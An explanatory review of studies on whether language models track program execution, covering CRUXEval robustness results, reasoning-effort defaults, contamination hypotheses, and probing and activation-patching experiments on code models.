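Adding one instruction and one example raised GPT-5.2's score from 14.77% to 80.58%, about its level on ordinary inputs. The model could therefore work out most of the exceptions, and its first score was low mainly because of how it interpreted the task. Spiess and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may follow them too literally.

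With the combined prompt, Gemini got 99.34% of ordinary inputs right, GPT-5 Nano 96.89% and GPT-5.2 76.00%, so all three could usually tell a run that crashes from one that doesn't. This rules out predicting crashes everywhere as the main explanation for their results on the test made up entirely of crashes, where that strategy would also score well.

The prompt's wording doesn't explain everything. Even with the original prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 83% of the `KeyError` cases, in which a program looks up a missing dictionary entry, but only 5% of the `TypeError` cases. If it had only been following the instruction to give a value, it should have missed both kinds about equally often. But there were only 54 `KeyError` cases, and they may come from a few similar programs.

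Spiess and colleagues' table shows that GPT-5.2 and Gemini did slightly worse on the 73 cases of `AttributeError` than on `TypeError`, although they call `TypeError` the hardest of the more frequent exceptions for all three models. A program raises `AttributeError` when it tries to use a property or method that a value doesn't have.

### Which models were reasoning

Spiess and colleagues used the default API settings, which differ between models in how much the model reasons before it answers. The default reasoning effort is "none" for GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, *Using GPT-5.2*), "medium" for GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025) and "high" for Gemini 3 Pro (Google, *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*).

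The study therefore probably compared GPT-5.2 answering directly against the other two models in reasoning mode. OpenAI's guide advises developers who leave reasoning effort at "none" to encourage the model to outline its steps. CRUXEval's prompt instead forbids any extra output.

A score between 76% and 80% is not surprising for a strong model that answers directly. GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode, scored 78.8% in Gao and colleagues' tests of direct answering, though on different programs. The guide recommends GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to "none" as a replacement for GPT-4.1.

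So the study doesn't show that GPT-5.2 understands code less well than GPT-5 Nano, a far cheaper model. It also gives little evidence that frontier models as a group are brittle, since the two that reasoned by default held up well. But the default setting can't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original questions. If it answered those directly too, it should have scored about the same on them as on the rest.

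### Why GPT-5.2 did so well on the original questions

Spiess and colleagues also ran the combined prompt, with its additions about types and exceptions, on the inputs that don't cause a crash. With the other results, this gives six scores for GPT-5.2:

| Program and input | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original program, original input | Original | 99.12% |
| Original program, new inputs | Original | 79.61% |
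| Changed syntax, original input | Original | 76.40% |
| Random names, original input | Original | 75.75% |
| Original program, original input | Combined | 76.17% |
| Original program, new inputs | Combined | 75.98% |

With the combined prompt, the gap between original and new inputs shrinks from 19.5 points to 0.2 because the score on the original inputs falls by 23 points. Five of the six scores lie between 75% and 80%. The one that needs explaining is the higher score on the unmodified benchmark, where GPT-5.2 missed six of the original inputs. At its error rate on the new inputs, it would have missed about 139.

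Spiess and colleagues discuss the effect of the combined prompt mainly as a drop from about 81% to 76% over all inputs, which hides the difference between old and new ones. They found that in about 4% of the cases GPT-5.2 had previously got right, it now wrongly predicted an exception. That could account for much of the small loss on new inputs. It could explain the large loss on the original inputs only if the false exceptions were concentrated there, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. (They also write that the combined prompt improved Gemini's scores on both kinds of input, but in their table its score on new inputs slips from 99.36% to 99.33%.)

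Contamination is one possible explanation. CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025. If GPT-5.2 had memorised the answers, it would lose that advantage on new inputs.

The combined prompt, however, keeps the program and the final assertion and changes only the instructions and an example above them. If GPT-5.2 were relying on memory, it would have to recall an answer with one set of instructions and fail to recall it with another. This could happen if the training data contained complete prompts followed by their answers. It is less plausible if the model had seen only the functions.

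The other two models could also have been trained on the benchmark. Gemini's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, and GPT-5 Nano's is 31 May 2024 according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 nano* page. Since both did as well on new inputs as on the original ones, contamination isn't needed to explain their scores. Spiess and colleagues call GPT-5.2 the newer model, but they compare the date of its model version, December 2025, with Gemini's knowledge cutoff.

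A difference between runs would explain the numbers more simply. If GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering only on the original benchmark, one would expect it to score about 99% there, the same as Gemini, and everywhere else to score at the level it reaches when answering directly, which is the pattern in the table. This is a guess, and the study reports nothing to suggest that the settings changed. An unannounced change of model is less likely, since OpenAI lists only one dated version of GPT-5.2.

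Spiess and colleagues offer a third explanation, that GPT-5 Nano may be better *regularised* than GPT-5.2. Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They cite research on *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with less precision and can have this effect. In its announcement, OpenAI describes GPT-5 Nano only as a smaller size of GPT-5 and doesn't mention quantisation. The hypothesis is hard to separate from contamination, because a model that fits the benchmark's own questions too closely has in effect memorised them. The difference in default reasoning effort already offers a simple explanation for why GPT-5 Nano did better on new inputs.

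The data do not decide between these explanations. A few inexpensive tests would help:

- Running the original benchmark several times with the reasoning effort set explicitly would show whether the 99% is repeatable in direct answering.
- Rewording the original prompt without changing its content would show whether the score depends on the exact text.
- Comparing the wrong answers on new inputs with the outputs for the original inputs would show whether GPT-5.2 was repeating remembered answers.

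GPT-5.2 got about four in five of the new inputs right. Whichever explanation is correct, it can't have done that by recalling the benchmark's answers.

### Other tests of reasoning models

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a repeat of the new-input test with reasoning switched on, though it uses different programs. It tested four reasoning models on 427 Python programs from two other benchmarks, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. Each program came with five regular inputs, five edge cases such as empty strings or very large numbers, and two invalid inputs that make it raise an error. The study prompted the models to write out their reasoning and pay attention to control flow and data flow.

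DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini (labelled GPT-4o in parts of the study), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 got between 85% and 98% right in every category. On invalid inputs, which the models only had to recognise as invalid, they scored between 85.5% and 98.2%. That is far above GPT-5.2's 14.77% with the original CRUXEval prompt and close to the results with the prompt that mentions exceptions. The models failed on edge cases about twice as often as on regular inputs.

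Errors clustered by program here too. On the regular inputs from LiveCodeBench, Claude gave 127 wrong answers out of 1,315. It got all five inputs right for 72% of the programs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if its errors had been independent. So clustering is not limited to GPT-5.2 or to direct answering.

Abdollahi and colleagues also read the models' written steps to find where each failed answer went wrong. Nearly half of the failures on valid inputs were computation errors. In one, Gemini added 2, 3, 1 and 4/2 and got 9 instead of 8, then carried the mistake into later steps. A model that makes this kind of error is tracking the program's state, at least in its written steps, but miscalculates. In another case, Claude treated `range(-11, 0, -1)` as counting from −11 up to −1. The step of −1 means Python counts downwards, and since −11 is already below 0, the loop never runs.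 Misreading a function this way can cause wrong answers on several inputs to the same program.

CRUXEval itself is now too easy for models that can run code. In a pilot test reported in *Codoku* (2026), a coding agent based on the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 of its output and input prediction tasks. Such an agent can run the function, so its score is not evidence of a world model. In *Codoku*'s own puzzles, agents must fill in the missing parts of a program so that it meets given conditions, and the best agent solved only 54% of the large ones.

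*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) provides harder questions for current models without such tools. It uses 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests, and each of its 400 cases has a shorter and a longer run. One program, for example, keeps several running counts as it reads a string of zeros and ones, which has 5 characters in the short run and 1,002 in the long one. The table shows two models' accuracy with high reasoning effort and with reasoning off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the provider's minimal setting.

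| Model and setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

Reasoning roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the outputs. That difference is much larger than the gap between GPT-5.2 and the two reasoning models on CRUXEval's new inputs. This is good evidence that the reasoning setting alone can produce a gap of that size, so comparing models with different default settings can be misleading.

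Comparing shorter and longer runs also improves on the decision counts, because the program stays the same. With the longer input, models with high reasoning effort went from correct to wrong on 339 answers about Python programs, and from wrong to correct on only 26. Longer inputs can also lead to larger numbers, different branches and longer outputs, so the length of the run may not be the only cause. Across different programs, the number of branches in the source code was not consistently linked to errors.

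The last column shows how often the models gave the correct values of certain variables partway through the longer run. GPT-5.6 Sol with high effort did so in 65.5% of cases, while it gave the right final output in 77.0%. Part of the difference may come from the format, since these questions required several values at once. But a model can also reach a correct output without the intermediate values, for instance by finding a formula for the result. *CoRE* also reports correct outputs from models that got the intermediate states wrong.

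## Reading program state from a model's hidden states

Outputs alone are weak evidence of what a model represents. Researchers can look for the execution state directly in an open model, because anyone can inspect its internal numbers.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps the running total of a loop. She gives the model many programs and saves its hidden state at a chosen token and layer. She also runs each program and notes the true total at that point, so every saved vector h has a label. The simplest probe multiplies the vector by a table of weights W, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability for each possible label:

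p(label | h) = softmax(W h + b)

Training adjusts only W and b, not the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on programs left out of its training. If the probe predicts the totals much better than chance, the hidden states contain information about them. This kind of probe is *linear*. A probe with one or two hidden layers can find information stored in a more complicated form.

But the hidden states also contain information about the program's text, and the text and input together determine the running total. A powerful enough probe could learn to run the program itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes that label English words as nouns, verbs and so on. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A language model can't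 have learned these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang measure a probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second is powerful enough that it could have learned much of the task without relying on the language model's hidden states.

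Even a selective probe shows only that someone outside the model can read the information, not that the rest of the model can decode it. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) draws this distinction for code.

The best-known precedent is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small network on move lists from 20 million random games of Othello, without the board or the rules. Only 0.01% of the moves the network predicted were illegal. A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the hidden states until the probe's output was a board with one square changed. The network's new predictions mostly fit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. This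 is good evidence that the network uses the board state. Linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) got them to work by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher's labels don't match how the network stores the state.

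### A robot in a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, applied this approach to code. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their grids have 8 × 8 squares, some of which contain obstacles or markers. Their version of the language has five commands: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. It has no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

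Each training example has five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a run, followed by a program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. The examples never show the grids partway through a run. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on this text, using only next-token prediction.

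The model then wrote programs for 10,000 new sets of grids. For the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs were correct. At one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` commands for every set. Its programs then became more varied, and about 25% were correct three-quarters of the way through. In the last quarter of training the figure rose to 92.4%.

Jin and Rinard saved the model's hidden states at regular intervals during its training, as it wrote programs. They averaged the states over the layers to get one vector of 1,024 numbers per command, and ran each unfinished program to find the robot's true state. They then used these vectors to train probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. At the end of the model's training, it was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1%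 for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for one with two.

During the second half of training, the probes' scores rose almost in step with the share of correct programs (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). That alone is weak evidence that the model needs the robot's state to write correct programs, because many things improve together as a model trains.

The model probably wasn't just recalling the memorised results of whole programs as intermediate states. The training programs all had at least six commands, so the training data never included the result of a shorter one. After one to five commands, the most powerful probe still got the robot's direction right 87% to 89% of the time. Its accuracy on position fell from 93% after one command to 75% after five, as one would expect if small errors add up. Jin and Rinard did find signs of some recall. For example, the linear probe read the direction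 more accurately after six commands than after five.

### Giving the commands new meanings

The remaining worry is that the hidden states contain only a list of the commands so far, and that the probe learned to execute it. Random labels can't test this, because they don't follow any rules that a probe could learn to apply to a list of commands. Jin and Rinard instead gave the commands new meanings in two ways, which they call "flip" and "adversarial":

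| Command | Ordinary meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | move | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |

The test then has four steps:

1. Keep the trained model, the programs it wrote and the hidden states saved along the way.
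2. Run the same programs from the same starting grids, but with the new meanings. Take a robot that faces north and the program `turnRight`, `move`. Ordinarily it ends up one square to the east, facing east. Under flip it ends up one square to the west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings it ends up one square to the north, facing west.
3. Train new probes to predict these new states from the *old* hidden states.
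4. Compare their scores with those of the original probes.

A probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the ordinary ones if the hidden states contain only a list of commands, and less easily if they contain the robot's actual state. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Probe | Ordinary | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
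| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did better with the ordinary meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states contain more than a record of the text. They expected performance to drop less under flip, because a probe that can recover the robot's real path can often mirror it to get the flipped one.

Only the gaps between the columns count as evidence, though, not the full 82.3%. The most powerful probe still scored 76.1% under meanings the model had never encountered, so the probe itself must have computed much of the answer.

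### How much the control rules out

The adversarial meanings are also harder to track. Ordinarily, two of the five commands turn the robot, and the two marker commands don't affect anything the probe has to predict. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five commands turn the robot, so a probe has more to track even if it works from a bare list of commands. But this extra difficulty can't easily explain why the gap was close to zero in the middle of training and appeared only towards the end. The flip meanings are exactly as hard as the ordinary ones, and the gap for them is between 1.7 and 5.9 points.

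A more serious problem is that the model's prompt contains the "after" grids, which show where the robot ends up under the *ordinary* meanings. These grids help a probe for the ordinary states more than a probe for the new states, so the ordinary probe could do better even if the hidden states contained only a record of the prompt and the commands.

In a further experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the "after" grids with empty ones and fed the model the original programs command by command. The gap between the ordinary and flip meanings fell from 5.9 points to 0.4 for the linear probe and from 1.7 to 0.2 for the most powerful probe. The gap between the ordinary and adversarial meanings stayed between 7 and 12.5 points. Jin and Rinard take the results as further support for their conclusion, but the flip result suggests that the "after" grids accounted for much of the original gap. That result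 isn't decisive, because the model had never seen empty grids in training and may not have worked normally.

The experiment also leaves open whether the model *uses* the robot's state. Jin and Rinard changed what the probes had to learn, but unlike the Othello researchers, they didn't change the model's hidden states to see whether it would write a different program. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports such interventions on a small transformer that looks up the values of variables in 17-line programs. They show that the network uses its hidden states as a memory for variable assignments. Each of these networks learned one narrow task, so the results don't show that a general model does the same with ordinary Python.

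### Does an internal signal of correct code survive edits?

Much of the probing of general models on code looks for something else, namely whether a program is correct. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how stable such a signal is in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model correct and incorrect solutions to the same tasks and subtracted the average hidden states:

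v = mean(h of correct programs) − mean(h of incorrect programs)

The vector v is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new program scores higher the further its hidden state lies along v. The main test was to pick the correct program from four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The tasks came from HumanEval, which has 164 self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use outside libraries.

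They tried 576 combinations of models, benchmarks, prompts, training data and ways of computing the direction, and found none that was best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, one version of the method picked the right program 71% to 77% of the time when it averaged the hidden states over the whole program, but only 48% to 54% when it used the last token. On HumanEval, the last token worked better.

The incorrect programs in these tests were language models' failed attempts, which can differ from the correct solution in names, structure and approach. To isolate the error, Ribeiro and colleagues made small edits that changed the meaning of correct solutions, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, and kept the programs that then failed their tests. They also had a language model rewrite many of the faulty programs in a different style without changing how they failed.

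A direction computed from these pairs identified the correct solution in new pairs of the same kind 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. It did much worse at choosing among the four candidates. The table gives those scores in per cent, averaged over models, prompts and choice of token.

| Incorrect programs used to find the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
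| Failed attempts by language models | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| Correct solutions with one small error | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| The same, with rewritten versions added | 19.0 | 48.5 |

Adding the rewritten versions made almost no difference, so the signal doesn't seem to depend much on variable names or style. But on BigCodeBench, the direction that picks out small errors did worse than guessing when judging independent attempts, partly because the layer that worked best for the edited pairs was the wrong one for the candidates. Even with the best layer, it reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction based on failed attempts. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that spotting a small error in a known solution and judging an independent attempt are different properties.

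A simpler explanation for the high scores on the edited pairs could be that the direction reflects how natural or familiar the code looks, which would be pattern matching. In each pair, the correct program was the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one was an altered copy. Rewriting the correct solutions as well would test this explanation, but Ribeiro and colleagues rewrote only the incorrect ones.

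Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found another shortcut in predictors of program correctness for two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The predictors carried over fairly well from one benchmark to another, but largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing good from bad solutions to the same problem.

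### Present and future properties in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, as they worked on 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. With up to ten attempts per task, the study collected 22.4 million hidden states from 22,714 attempts.

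After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it failed a test that used to pass. They trained a linear probe for each property and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. Each result is an AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case with the property than to a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.50.

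| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a passing test | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The low values in the first row come from SWE-Bench-Verified, where more than 92% of the programs parsed, so the probe had few broken ones to learn from. Probes for passing all tests also worked on the benchmark they weren't trained on, with AUCs of about 0.65 to 0.78.

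As a control, Silva and colleagues trained the same probes on shuffled labels, and the AUC fell to 0.50. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, which gave each word a consistent random label, so a powerful probe could learn the labels and do well on new sentences. Shuffled labels can't be predicted on new tasks, so a probe would score about 0.50 however much of the real task it had learned for itself.

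The hidden states could also reflect simpler clues than the program itself. An agent runs tests as it works, so it may simply have read a message that three of them failed. Some tasks are also easier than others, and the task description may be enough to tell which.

Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the same properties up to 50 steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether a program would pass all tests fell from 0.77 to about 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on SWE-Bench-Verified, and from 0.82 to about 0.65 on SWE-Bench-Pro. They call this range of about 25 steps the agent's *latent programming horizon* and conclude that agents anticipate programs they haven't yet written.

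A simpler explanation is that the properties rarely change, because they can change only when the agent edits the code, and the median attempt makes only two edits in 52 steps. A probe that reads the program's present state, or just the task's difficulty, would therefore often be right about the future too. Difficulty would also explain why the AUC was still about 0.60 on SWE-Bench-Pro after 50 steps.

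Silva and colleagues compare their probes with chance, but a better baseline is to guess that nothing will change. Jin and Rinard used this baseline when they probed for the robot's future states. The guess was right 83.9% of the time one command ahead and 75.6% two commands ahead. Their best probe scored 79.2% and 77.3%, so it did worse than the baseline one command ahead and slightly better two commands ahead.

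Silva and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the agents use any of this information. Campos and colleagues come closer to showing use, with a form of activation patching. They had a model judge whether programs were correct, and searched for a part of the hidden state that would transfer the model's verdict when copied from one run into another. When the programming language changed, a probe on this part was the best predictor of whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was right, but the advantage didn't hold consistently for gpt-oss.

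### A property of the code or the state of a run

A model could represent whether a program is correct without representing its execution state, much as an experienced programmer can suspect that a messy function is wrong without tracing it. Correctness depends on the whole program and its task, whereas execution state belongs to one moment of one run and changes with the input.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) uses a probe on the prompt's hidden state to predict whether a model's code will be correct, before the model has written any code. There is no program to execute at that point, so the signal can't be a record of its execution. It may simply reflect how hard the task looks.

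Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, looked for execution state itself. They ran Python solutions from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, and trained probes on four code models to read the final value of a variable. For three of the models, the probes were about three times as accurate as a guess among all possible values. But many of the right values already appeared in the prompt, and none of the probes clearly beat a guess among the values there, which would be right about 31% of the time.

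A similar problem arose with CRUXEval. When a model was about to give its answer, a probe could read the function's input at 13 to 16 times the chance rate, but its output at only 3 to 5 times. The input is in the prompt, whereas the model has to compute the output.

These results don't show that the models lack execution state. The study focused mainly on questions that a model answers wrongly, where it may well have lost track of the state. On CRUXEval, each model made only 7 to 12 errors, while Ravulapalli and Chadha had planned for at least 40. In a simpler test, in which six models followed one variable through a program, probes often found the correct value even when the model gave a wrong one. But the probes never did better than the model's output scores, which often ranked the correct value second.

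Ravulapalli and Chadha write that a decisive test needs values that don't appear in the prompt, enough errors to analyse, and a comparison with the model's output scores. The running total of 8 for the list `[1, 3, 5, 7]` would meet the first requirement.

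## The same computation written as a loop and as separate steps

A programmer can repeat a step four times by putting it in a loop or by writing it out four times. Programmers call rewriting a loop as separate steps *loop unrolling*. Apart from the loop's counter, the variables go through the same values in both forms, so a model that tracks state should be about equally accurate on both.

### Five edits to the form of a program

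Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested unrolling and four other edits on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. The others rename variables, change `for` loops into `while` loops, turn comparisons around (`2 < n` instead of `n > 2`), and swap the branches of an `if` statement while negating its condition. Their unrolling is only partial. It shortens the loop by one or two rounds and puts copies of its body underneath:

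```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums) - 1:
        n = nums[i]
        if n > 2:
            total += n
        i += 1
    if len(nums) > i:
        n = nums[i]
        if n > 2:
            total += n
        i += 1
    return total
```

For `[1, 3, 5]`, the loop handles 1 and 3, and the copy handles 5.

The first version of the study covered six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After loop unrolling, their scores fell by an average of about 4 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 2 on CRUXEval. A revised version with nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, reports losses of 17 to 70 points, larger than those from any other edit. The table gives some of the revised LiveCodeBench scores, in per cent, from a talk by Orvalho (2026), *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs*.

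| Model | Original | `while` loop | Turned comparison | New names | Swapped branches | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 46.8 | 30.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 37.8 | 44.1 | 54.7 | 33.2 | 15.4 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 40.1 | 48.9 | 62.4 | 40.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 72.4 | 81.0 | 98.5 | 78.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 55.3 | 76.0 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 29.6 |

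The last column probably exaggerates the effect of unrolling, because it gives correct answers as a share of all the programs in the benchmark, including those with no suitable loop to unroll. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how many programs they could unroll. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both nearly perfect on the original programs, ended up within a point of each other, and every model in the talk kept between 24% and 33% of its original score on both benchmarks. We would expect these results if only about three in ten programs had an unrolled version and the models did about as well on those versions as on the originals.

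That would also explain why the two versions of the study report different results. SemCoder, a model trained to describe how code executes, got 48% of the original LiveCodeBench programs right in both versions. After unrolling, it scored 48% in the first version and 15% in the revised one. The revised score is close to 48% of three-tenths, which is about 14%.

Some of the smaller drops may have the same cause, since not every program has a `for` loop or an `if` with two branches. Gemini's 32-point loss after renaming needs another explanation, because nearly every program has names to change. Spiess and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point when they gave CRUXEval's variables random names. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska set a 90-second limit, which may have cut off a model that reasons at length.

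The first version has better evidence that the form of a program matters. SemCoder solved 48% of the original LiveCodeBench programs and 49% of the renamed ones, but it solved 72% in at least one of the two forms. Some programs had two renamed variants, which gave the model an extra chance to solve them. SemCoder ran without randomness, so a second attempt at the same text should have given the same answer. The new names therefore changed many answers from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right, although the average hardly moved. A model that guesses from surface features could behave like this, but so could one that tracks state and often only just gets the answer right or wrong.

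### Correct answers with faulty explanations

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also asked each model to explain its answer in at most 1,000 tokens. If the answer was wrong, they told most models so and let them try again, up to about five times. Experts then read the LiveCodeBench explanations and judged whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound.

In the first version, 61% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, the smallest model, came with flawed reasoning. The figure was about 50% for Mistral, 16% for SemCoder and 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder. In the revised version, it was 0.2% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

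One program, `isAcronym`, joins the first letters of a list of words and checks whether the result matches a given string. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it compares "aa" with "a" and returns false. Mistral answered correctly but gave the false reason that "apple" does not begin with "a". A guess has a good chance of being right when a function can only return true or false.

The feedback makes guessing even easier. GraniteCode first answered true to the same question, and after it was told this was wrong, the only answer left was false. Its new explanation gave the first letters as "an", which is also wrong, yet Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this case as an example of sound reasoning. In another of their examples, Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. After feedback it gave the correct answer, 7, but it listed only six numbers: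 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If the experts judged other cases as generously, flawed reasoning was even more common among the weaker models than reported.

A flawed explanation is still weak evidence of how the model found its answer, because many of the published replies give the answer first. GPT-5.2, for example, was asked for the largest product of one or more of the numbers −4, −5 and −4, which is 20. It answered 80, then wrote in its explanation that all three multiply to −80. In such cases the answer must have come from the hidden states, not from the explanation.

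### When an answer is available and when it is ready

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, traced how an answer develops inside Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 28 layers. They cite the large unrolling drop as their motivation and compare fully unrolled programs with matching loops. Here is one pair, slightly shortened and with some names changed. The comments show the values of `a` and `b`:

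```python
def advance(rounds, a, b):
    for _ in range(rounds):
        a, b = b, a + 1
    return a

out = advance(4, 3, 4)
```

```python
def advance():
    a, b = 3, 4
    a, b = b, a + 1    # 4, 4
    a, b = b, a + 1    # 4, 5
    a, b = b, a + 1    # 5, 5
    a, b = b, a + 1    # 5, 6
    return a

out = advance()
```

Both programs return 5. The prompt ends with a comment that stops just before the value of `out`, so the model's next token is its answer. All answers are single digits, and the model can't write out any steps first.

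Chen and colleagues define two stages. An answer reaches *availability* at the first layer where a linear probe can read the correct digit from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. It reaches *readiness* at the first layer where the probe is right *and* the model's own remaining layers can turn the same hidden state into the correct digit without access to the code. They test the second condition with activation patching:

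1. Run the full prompt and save the last token's hidden state after a given layer.
2. Start a second run that contains only the unfinished comment and no code.
3. After the same layer of this run, replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the *logits*, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token.
5. Subtract the logits from a run of the same comment without any replacement.

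The probability of each digit is then

p = softmax( z_patched − z_baseline )

where z_patched and z_baseline are the logits from steps 4 and 5. The subtraction matters because the bare comment already favours some digits, especially 1. The most likely digit is typically about fifteen times as probable as the least likely one. Without the subtraction, a test could count this preference as information from the program.

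In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, readiness came an average of 10.7 layers after availability, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across the 16 models studied, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. These averages include only programs that reached both stages, and readiness can't come first because its definition requires a correct probe. In a fairer comparison, the probe was right at least as early as the patched run for 74% of programs. A lucky reading at one layer could also make an answer seem available too soon, but the average gap remained around 10 layers when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row.

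It is less certain what early availability means. Averaged over the 16 models, answers to loop programs became available at about 12% of the depth, which would be the third or fourth layer of 28. A model seems unlikely to have carried out up to four updates by then. The probe may instead predict the digit from clues such as the starting values and the number of rounds, which vary little between programs. Chen and colleagues checked that their probes had trained properly, but did not include a control task like Hewitt and Liang's.

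Readiness is the stronger of the two measures because it relies on the model's own computation. Chen and colleagues checked this measure by leaving the code in the prompt and blocking the question's access to the code after a chosen layer. Accuracy rose across the layers in almost the same way as with patching (a correlation of 0.98). They also copied hidden states into a differently worded prompt and let the model choose any token, without subtracting a baseline. The model produced the correct digit in 3% to 18% of cases before readiness, depending on the kind of program and the layer, and in 20% to 44% at readiness. So readiness marks a real change, but even at readiness the answer didn't carry over to the new prompt in most cases.

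### Where the two forms separate

Chen and colleagues sort the programs by whether the answer becomes ready and what happens next. The table shows the share in each category for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, based on 4,050 programs of each form. It leaves out the 1.6% of programs in each form for which the probe never found the answer.

| Name of outcome | What happens | Loop | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Ready, and the output is correct | 35.5% | 28.0% |
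| Overprocessed | Ready, but the output is wrong | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| Misresolved | Never ready; late layers settle on one wrong digit | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| Unresolved | Never ready; late layers settle on no digit | 23.8% | 34.9% |

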